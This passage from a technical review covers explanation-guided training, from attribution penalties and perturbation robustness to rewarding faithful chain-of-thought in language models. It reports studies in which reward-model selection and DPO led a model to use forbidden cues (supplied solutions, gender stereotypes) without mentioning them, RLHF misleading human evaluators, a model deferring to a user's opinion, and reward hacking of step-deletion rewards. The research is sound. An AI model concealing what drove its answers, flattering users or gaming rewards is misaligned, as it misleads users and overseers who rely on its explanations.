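These results don't show that relying on rationale words is harmful, because the constraint was extreme and pushed the penalty almost as low as it could go. Words outside a rationale can also be real evidence. "Not", for example, matters a great deal in a review, whether or not a rationale includes it. A moderate shift towards the rationale might have done less harm. The gain in plausibility also carried over only partly to the long reviews, where constrained rollout raised the plausibility of input × gradient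 from 58.1 to 59.3, compared with a rise from 50.7 to 67.6 on the original data.

The study covers one task and one pre-trained model. Ferreira and colleagues think other tasks are unlikely to give a different result, but this seems too confident given how much Kamp and colleagues' results varied between models and tasks.

### Requiring stable predictions instead

A model should still predict the correct label when an irrelevant feature changes. Heo and colleagues propose checking for this during training by changing the feature and looking at the model's prediction, instead of requiring small gradients.

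Their argument against gradient penalties generalises the caption example. They analyse a Gaussian process, a statistical method for fitting smooth functions to data, and require the slope with respect to the irrelevant feature to be zero at every training point. Away from those points, the output still changes with the feature, and the change is small only if the whole function is very smooth. Some steps of the proof are approximate, so it describes how the problem scales but does not give an exact guarantee.

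They also show the effect in a small network with two input features, one of them irrelevant. With a gradient penalty and no weight decay, the boundary between the classes had the right direction next to each training point but curved between the points. Strong weight decay straightened it. This may be why Ghitu and colleagues found that the penalty's success on Decoy MNIST depended heavily on weight decay. But weight decay acts on all features, so it can also weaken the model's response to the relevant ones.

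The alternative loss adds the worst error that a change to the marked features can cause:

$$\sum_n \Big[\ell\big(f(x_n), y_n\big) + \alpha \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty \le \kappa} \ell\big(f(x_n + \epsilon \odot m_n), y_n\big)\Big]$$

Here ℓ is the prediction loss, the mask $m_n$ is 1 for irrelevant features and 0 elsewhere, κ is the largest change allowed to any one feature, and α is the weight of the new term. In the caption example, κ = 1 lets x fall from 1 to 0, which sharply lowers the output and sharply raises the loss. With κ = 0.1, x can fall only to 0.9, which lowers the output from 1 to 0.972 and would hardly affect training.

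Finding the exact maximum is usually impossible, so Heo and colleagues compare three approximations:

- Random noise: average the loss over random changes to the marked features.
- Worst-case search: take seven gradient steps towards the change that raises the loss most. The search can miss the true worst case.
- Guaranteed bounds: pass a range of possible values through the network and train on the worst output in the final range. If a unit computes 2a + 3b, with a = 1 and b anywhere between 0 and 1, its range is 2 to 5. Heo and colleagues recommend this only for small networks.

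They also prove an upper limit on how much the output can change. This limit is proportional to the largest distance between any possible input and the nearest input on which training has made the loss small. If training covers the whole range of the irrelevant feature, the limit is zero and the model needs no extra smoothing.

### What the perturbations achieved

The table shows accuracy on the worst group of test images for three tasks. In the decoy task, a patch that reveals the label fills half of each image. In the plant task, the network separates healthy leaves from diseased ones, and Heo and colleagues replaced the background of the test images with a single average colour. The third task uses the skin lesion images with coloured patches.

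| Training | Half-image decoy | Plant leaves | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% |
| Input-gradient penalty | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% |
| Random noise | 19.5% | 64.5% | 55.2% |
| Worst-case search | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% |
| Guaranteed bounds | 47.6% | 73.8% | 64.2% |
| Search and gradient penalty | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% |
| Bounds and gradient penalty | 95.0% | 80.1% | 65.2% |

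Worst-case search and guaranteed bounds were more accurate than the gradient penalty on the worst group in every task, although slightly less accurate on average on the decoy task. Random noise helped much less. The combinations solved the decoy task almost completely, and the gradients may explain why. With the gradient penalty alone, the typical gradient over the decoy was tiny (0.0023), but it was still about a quarter the size of the gradient over the digit, because the penalty had made the network less responsive to everything. With guaranteed bounds alone, the gradient over the decoy was much larger (6.7) but only a twentieth the size of the gradient over the digit. A network can therefore achieve a low penalty by responding weakly to all its inputs, so the ratio of the two gradients is more informative than the size of the decoy gradient.

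Heo and colleagues also explain why perturbations work poorly when many features are irrelevant. In their example, a linear model has one relevant feature that gives the answer with some noise and D irrelevant features that each give it exactly. Training adds random noise to the irrelevant features. If the relevant feature is ten times as precise as one noisy irrelevant feature, its weight is 10/(10 + D). This weight falls from 0.91 with one irrelevant feature to 0.09 with 100, because averaging 100 noisy copies removes most of the noise and recovers the answer. Half an image contains hundreds of such irrelevant pixels.

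Heo and colleagues added noise to regions that people had marked as irrelevant in about 600 photographs of six kinds of animal. Accuracy fell by 8.9 points for the ordinary network, 6.1 with the gradient penalty, 3.6 with worst-case search and 0.8 with search and the gradient penalty combined. This directly tests whether the networks rely on those regions, but it favours the last two, which had trained on changes to the same kind of region.

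They also ran the decoy task on a small vision transformer, where a penalty on attention maps raised average accuracy only from 10.0% to 19.0%, while worst-case search reached 64.6%. The weak result for attention fits Ferreira and colleagues' findings on text.

The skin images show that a network can be stable under small changes to a feature and still rely on it. Heo and colleagues took benign images with patches and painted over each patch with its average colour. Accuracy fell from 99.0% to 62.2% for the network trained with worst-case search, from 98.5% to 81.6% for the one trained with guaranteed bounds, and from 99.6% to 82.5% for the one trained with both the bounds and the gradient penalty. These figures varied widely between runs, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain, but all three networks apparently still treated the patch as a sign that a lesion was benign. Combining search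 with the gradient penalty raised accuracy on the worst group, benign images without patches, from 55.9% to 69.6%, but lowered accuracy on malignant images from 79.6% to 70.4%, a trade-off that a clinic might well reject.

The method needs the same masks as a gradient penalty, and Heo and colleagues left the effect of incomplete masks to later work. On the skin images, training with worst-case search took 4.9 times as long as ordinary training, or 7 times as long with the gradient penalty added. Training with guaranteed bounds took 2.2 times as long, or 3.5 times with the penalty.

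### Checks that expose the problem

The easiest check is to explain the trained model with methods that the penalty did not act on. In Ferreira and colleagues' experiment, top-layer attention alone suggested a large success, but DecompX showed otherwise. Dembinsky and colleagues found a similar divergence in their image benchmark, and they point to wider evidence that explanation maps can be altered without a matching change in the model's behaviour.

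Explanations from attribution methods that the penalty does not target sometimes improve too. On skin images, Friedrich and colleagues found that a Grad-CAM penalty reduced the share of the patch that was highlighted from 33.2% to 11.9% when measured with input gradients, and from 63.6% to 34.7% with LIME. But overall test accuracy was 88.4% with and without the penalty, so accuracy gave no independent evidence that the network relied less on the patches. Agreement between several attribution methods does not by itself prove that the model has stopped using a feature.

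A useful non-guided method should share as little as possible with the guided one. ALTI, which shares attention weights with a top-layer attention penalty, gave more favourable results than DecompX. The method's heatmaps should also depend on what the model has learned. Two standard tests check whether the heatmaps change when the model's weights are replaced with random numbers or when the model is trained on shuffled labels. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls these tests necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass both and still be uninformative. An engineer should also repeat any faithfulness test on the penalised model, because training can change how well a method works. Ferreira and colleagues reported their faithfulness tests for the unpenalised model.

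Researchers can check how far a penalty's effect extends through a deep network by computing attributions at each layer. If plausibility rises only in the layer that the penalty acts on, the rest of the network has probably changed little. In Ferreira and colleagues' models, constrained rollout made attributions more plausible throughout the network. This check is especially useful for attention and Grad-CAM, which are computed from a single layer, but it still depends on the attributions being faithful.

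Changing the input avoids that dependence. An engineer can remove the suspected shortcut, randomise it or move it to an example of another class, then measure how the predictions change. The alteration has to be large enough to matter, as the caption example shows, and should differ from any used in training. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend measuring probabilities or accuracy instead of raw scores, because adding the same function to every score can change the scores without affecting any prediction. It also helps to make an equally large change to a part of the input that should not matter, since a model can lose accuracy just because an altered image looks unfamiliar.

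## Rewarding plausible explanations written by language models

A large language model can explain its answer in words, and many models write a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before answering. Developers can train the model on a score for the whole response, including the explanation. The score usually comes from a reward model, a second network trained, often on human ratings, to estimate how good a response is. Best-of-N selection samples N responses and keeps the highest-scoring one, without further training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on pairs of responses, making the preferred one more likely and the other less likely.

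These methods favour responses with a high score R(x, z, y), where x is the prompt, z the written explanation and y the answer. An attribution penalty uses an explanation computed from the network itself, but a reward model receives only text, so two networks that write the same response get the same score even if one solved the problem and the other copied the answer. The score covers both answer and explanation, with no separate penalty weight, so a more convincing explanation can make up for a worse answer.

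### What reward models and judges respond to

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses the term "faithfulness bias" for a reward model's tendency to score plausible explanations above faithful ones. It argues that a reward model given only the text cannot distinguish real reasoning from a justification made up afterwards.

Experiments suggest that reward models mainly score coherence. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, found that removing the question from the input to reward models for mathematics changed their scores less than removing the solution steps. When a reward model picked the best of 16 solutions, average accuracy on four tests rose from 64.4% to 66.5% with the question visible and to 66.1% without it. Solutions often restate the problem, which may partly explain why the question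 added so little.

General-purpose language models also act as judges. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 14 of them to accept or reject answers to questions about images, keeping the answers the same while varying the explanations that came with them.

| Explanation shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
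|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Chain of thought | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

On average, explanations made the judges more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, but did not clearly make them worse at telling the two apart. Generic text that did not support the answer slightly increased rejections, so the content of the explanations mattered. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations, but training with most of the others would reward a model for defending its wrong answers well.

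People can be misled too. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that training on human feedback substantially raised evaluators' approval but barely raised correctness. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) suggests that scoring the reasoning text may itself encourage unfaithful explanations, whereas checking only the final answer puts less pressure on a model to produce reasoning that looks good.

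### Two tasks with a forbidden cue

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, who also ran the earlier experiment on guiding attention, tested in *Truthful or Fabricated?* (2025) whether reward models encourage language models to hide what they rely on. They built two tasks in which the prompt contains a useful cue and an instruction not to use it.

In Math Book, the model answers a multiple-choice algebra problem. The prompt includes a "math book" of three problems with solutions to two of them, including the one the model has to solve. The instruction forbids using the solutions. In BiasQA, the model fills a gap in a sentence with a male or female pronoun. The sentence mentions someone's profession, such as "toolmaker", and the instruction forbids relying on stereotypes about it.

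To measure how much a model relies on a cue, Ferreira and colleagues replace the cue and run the model again. They swap the solution for one to an unrelated problem, or the profession for a neutral word such as "person". If accuracy or the share of stereotypical answers falls, the model was using the cue. The larger the fall, the more often faithful explanations should mention the cue. Another language model checks whether they do. It agreed with human labels on 95% of a sample of Math Book responses but only 79% for BiasQA, so the BiasQA figures are less reliable.

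The main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B and two publicly available reward models, with a smaller Llama model as a check. In a preliminary test on Math Book, correct responses that mentioned using the solutions scored lower than those that did not. Without the instruction not to use the solutions, both kinds scored highly. The reward model therefore penalised violations only when the response mentioned them, because it had no way to detect hidden ones.

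### What selection and training changed

The table shows the effect of selecting the best of 16 responses with the larger reward model.

| | One response | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Math Book: accuracy with the solution | 75.2% | 93.6% |
| Math Book: accuracy without the solution | 56.4% | 78.6% |
| Math Book: responses that mention using the solution | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| BiasQA: stereotypical answers with the profession | 56.7% | 72.4% |
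| BiasQA: stereotypical answers without the profession | 49.1% | 51.5% |
| BiasQA: responses that mention using stereotypes | 23.3% | 30.3% |

The result is clearer on BiasQA, where selection raised the share of stereotypical answers by 15.7 percentage points when the profession was visible and by 2.4 points when it was not. Selection therefore favoured answers that depended on the profession, but mentions of stereotypes rose by only 7 points.

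Accuracy on Math Book rose from 75.2% to 93.6% with the solution and by even more without it, because the reward model is good at picking correct answers. The rise with the solution therefore doesn't show more copying. The gap between the two conditions shrank from 18.8 to 15.0 points, though with the smaller Llama model it grew from 11.8 to 17.5 points. Mentions of the solution fell only slightly, from about seven responses to four in a test set of 254. The model clearly uses the solution and hardly ever mentions it, but this experiment doesn't establish that selection made it use the solution more.

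Ferreira and colleagues also counted a response as unfaithful if it gave the cued answer without mentioning the cue and the answer changed when they removed the cue. The share of unfaithful responses rose steadily as they selected from more responses. However, they compared each selected response with a randomly chosen response to the prompt without the cue. Selected responses are more often correct, whatever the reason, so the share would probably have risen on Math Book even if selection had no effect on copying.

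Preference training gives better evidence. For each training prompt, the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten sampled responses formed a pair for DPO. With the larger reward model, Math Book accuracy rose from 74.8% to 81.6% with the forbidden solution available, but only from 56.7% to 57.7% without it. Most of the improvement therefore depended on the solution. Mentions of it rose much less than accuracy did, from 1.6% to 4.3%.

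On BiasQA, the gap between the rates of stereotypical answers with and without the profession grew from 4.8 to 17.6 points, while mentions of stereotypes stayed at about 26%. With the smaller reward model, the gap grew only to 7.9 points, so the effect depends on the reward model. The gap widened in seven of eight comparisons across both tasks, both reward models and two ways of generating answers.

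### Showing the reward model what drove the answer

The proposed remedy gives the reward model evidence that the response itself lacks. For each response, Ferreira and colleagues run the language model again without the cue. If the answer changes, they append a sentence to the original response stating that the model used the solutions or relied on stereotypes, before the reward model scores it. The reward model doesn't need retraining, and the only extra work is generating responses to the altered prompts.

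Two rules for adding the sentence were tried. The looser one adds it whenever removing the cue changes the answer. The stricter one adds it only if the original answer is correct (in Math Book) or stereotypical (in BiasQA) and the answer without the cue is not. If the correction works, the best-of-16 results should move closer to those in the bottom row.

| Best of 16 | Math Book accuracy | Mentions of the solution | BiasQA stereotypical answers | Mentions of stereotypes |
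|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scores | 93.6% | 1.7% | 72.4% | 30.3% |
| Looser rule | 92.3% | 2.2% | 65.7% | 30.3% |
| Stricter rule | 87.5% | 1.8% | 57.5% | 29.0% |
| Cue absent from the prompt | 78.6% | 0.0% | 51.5% | 8.1% |

The stricter rule closed 41% of the gap on Math Book and 71% on BiasQA, compared with 9% and 32% for the looser rule. Adding the sentence to every response had little effect, so the improvement came from the information about which responses depended on the cue. The remedy mainly selected answers that did not depend on the cue, because the explanations mentioned it about as often as before.

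With DPO, the stricter rule lowered the share of unfaithful explanations on BiasQA from 20.8% to 12.3%, slightly below the original model's 13.7%. On Math Book, the share fell from 27.2% to 23.6%, compared with 24.8% for the original model. When the majority answer from 16 samples was used instead, the Math Book share fell only from 33.9% to 32.5%, well above the original model's 27.2%.

Chance makes both rules noisy. Suppose a model ignores the solutions and has a 60% chance of getting any problem right on each attempt. The stricter rule will still trigger in 24% of cases (0.6 × 0.4), because the model will happen to be right with the solution and wrong without it. The looser rule will trigger at least twice as often. Running each prompt several times would reduce this noise but take more computation.

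The larger limitation is that someone has to know the cue in advance and be able to remove it cleanly. The stricter rule also requires knowing which answer the cue favours. Ferreira and colleagues tested the remedy on only two artificial tasks and, in a small trial, on programming questions, where it reduced reliance on supplied solutions in five of eight comparisons.

### Rewarding explanations that predict behaviour

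Researchers can also score an explanation by its counterfactual simulatability, which is how well it lets someone predict the model's answers to altered inputs. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives a simple example. A model says that dolphins swim because "all aquatic animals swim", so a reader would expect it to say that starfish swim too. If it says they don't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though the original answer was right.

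Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, train models on this test. They add a cue to a question, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours one answer, and record the model's answers with and without it. A second language model, the simulator, reads the question, the reasoning and the answer, then predicts what the model would answer without the cue. If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its reasoning, up to ten times, until the simulator predicts correctly. Training makes the model more likely to produce reasoning that leads to correct predictions and less likely to produce reasoning that doesn't.

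On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the simulator initially detected 12% of the answers that a cue had changed. After training, it detected 87% and wrongly attributed fewer than 3% of the other answers to the cue.

One example shows how this objective differs from plausibility. A user asks whether it was wrong to eat their husband's last doughnut and adds that they don't think it was. In its reasoning, the trained model writes that the act was inconsiderate but that it will adjust its answer to match the user's opinion, then concludes that nothing was wrong. Deferring to the user is a poor reason for a moral judgement, and a judge of plausibility would probably mark the explanation down. But the explanation lets a reader predict that the model would have answered differently without the user's opinion. Hase and Potts penalise the model only for explanations that mislead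 readers about whether it followed a cue, not for following one.

The improvement was much smaller, about 2 points of simulator accuracy, when the altered inputs were ordinary related questions, such as one that replaces "most" with "least". On two of the four datasets, accuracy rose because the model's answers became easier to predict, not because its reasoning became more informative. Gains did not transfer between cues and these questions in either direction. Training on cues that argue for an answer also barely helped with cues that argue against one.

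Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, use a simpler reward that needs no simulator:

$$r = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } M = I\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The variable I is 1 if inserting a word or phrase into the prompt changed the model's answer, and M is 1 if the explanation mentions the insertion. Half of the insertions in the balanced data changed the answer, so a model that always mentions the insertion, or never does, earns an average reward of only 0.5. In two 8-billion-parameter models, training raised the correlation between M and I from near zero to 0.54 and 0.40 for random words, and to 0.66 and 0.61 for opinions attributed to the user or someone else. The ability carried over to new datasets, but hardly at all between the two types of insertion.

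A weakness of this design is that I comes from the model's answers before training. If training changes those answers, the reward may teach the model to explain its old behaviour. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found in *Introspective Coupling* that this need not happen. They trained models on fixed labels describing how removing a cue would change the original model's answer, with an extra term that kept the answers close to the original ones. Some answers changed anyway. When a label no longer fitted the model's current behaviour, the explanation matched the current behaviour in 63% to 82% of cases, depending on the task. Without the extra term, explanations fitted the old behaviour better.

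They also copied internal activations from one prompt to another. Changes that shifted the answer tended to shift the explanation in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 for the model trained without the extra term. This is good evidence that the answer and the explanation can come to share internal computation. However, the explanations were fixed-format statements about one known cue, which are much easier to learn than a general account of why the model gave an answer.

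### Changing the explanation or the behaviour

If an explanation doesn't match a model's behaviour, training can change either one. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) treats these as separate choices. The model states a rule for handling a type of request, such as requests that encourage discrimination, and separately responds to actual requests of that type. A panel of language-model judges scores whether the response fits the rule. Explanation training adjusts the rules to fit the responses, and behaviour training does the reverse.

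To test the model's rules, a second language model read them and wrote new requests that the first model should refuse or accept under those rules. Before training, the model refused 36% of the requests it should have refused. Explanation training raised this to 92%, and the model still accepted 99% of the requests it should have accepted. Behaviour training raised the refusal rate to 62%. It also cut the success rate of harmful requests on a safety test from 15% to 0.5%, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 1% to 10%.

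Consistency alone is too easy to achieve. Pres and colleagues found that models tended to settle on rules such as "be safe", which fit almost any response and predict very little. They countered this with structured questions, extra rewards and judges who followed different ethical theories, since such judges should disagree more over a vague rule than a precise one. Training also needs both requests that the model accepts and requests that it refuses. If the model accepts every training request, a vague rule scores as well as an exact description of what the model refuses.

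Free-form explanations have proved harder to improve, and training on explanations of real behaviour can still produce text that is more plausible than accurate. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used an automated investigator to find unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations and test thousands of edits to the prompts. Models trained to predict whether an edit would change their behaviour did much better on new conversations and on planted cues. Training models to write open-ended explanations gave mixed results. The explanations helped weak simulators predict the effect of edits but misled strong ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

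A model may also be able to predict its own behaviour accurately without examining its own workings. Karvonen and colleagues trained one model on data about a second, and the first predicted the second's behaviour as well as the second did. An explanation that leads to accurate predictions is still useful to someone who wants to know what the model will do, but it may be a learned description of the model rather than a report of its reasoning.

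### What carries over from attribution penalties

As with the penalty on attention, the score can improve without any change in how the model reaches its answers. Ferreira and colleagues also cite developers' findings that training against the content of reasoning text can produce misleading text. Removing or altering the suspected feature is a useful check in both settings, but success on one kind of alteration is weak evidence of success on others.

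Written explanations are even less closely tied to the input. A fixed formula computes an attribution from the network's parameters and the input, so changing the attribution requires some change in what the formula measures. A written explanation is another output, and if the model writes it after answering, training can change it without affecting the answer. No gradient links the words "I worked this out from the equation" to the equation in the prompt. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) tries to create such a link. It uses an attribution method to find the most influential input word, then trains the model to name that word. It calls these targets "pseudo-faithful" because the attribution may be wrong.

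A chain of thought can help to produce the answer, whereas an ordinary heatmap describes a prediction that the network has already made. The model generates its answer from text that includes the written steps, so rewarding different steps can change both accuracy and behaviour. Developers could reward reasoning that the answer really depends on, but such rewards have loopholes. *CRoS* (2026) examines rewards calculated by deleting some of the steps and measuring how much the answer changes. Models trained this way wrote shorter, less informative reasoning that often did not explicitly derive the final answer. Deleting steps then removed information the model still needed, which raised the reward without making the reasoning a better account of how the model reached its answer.
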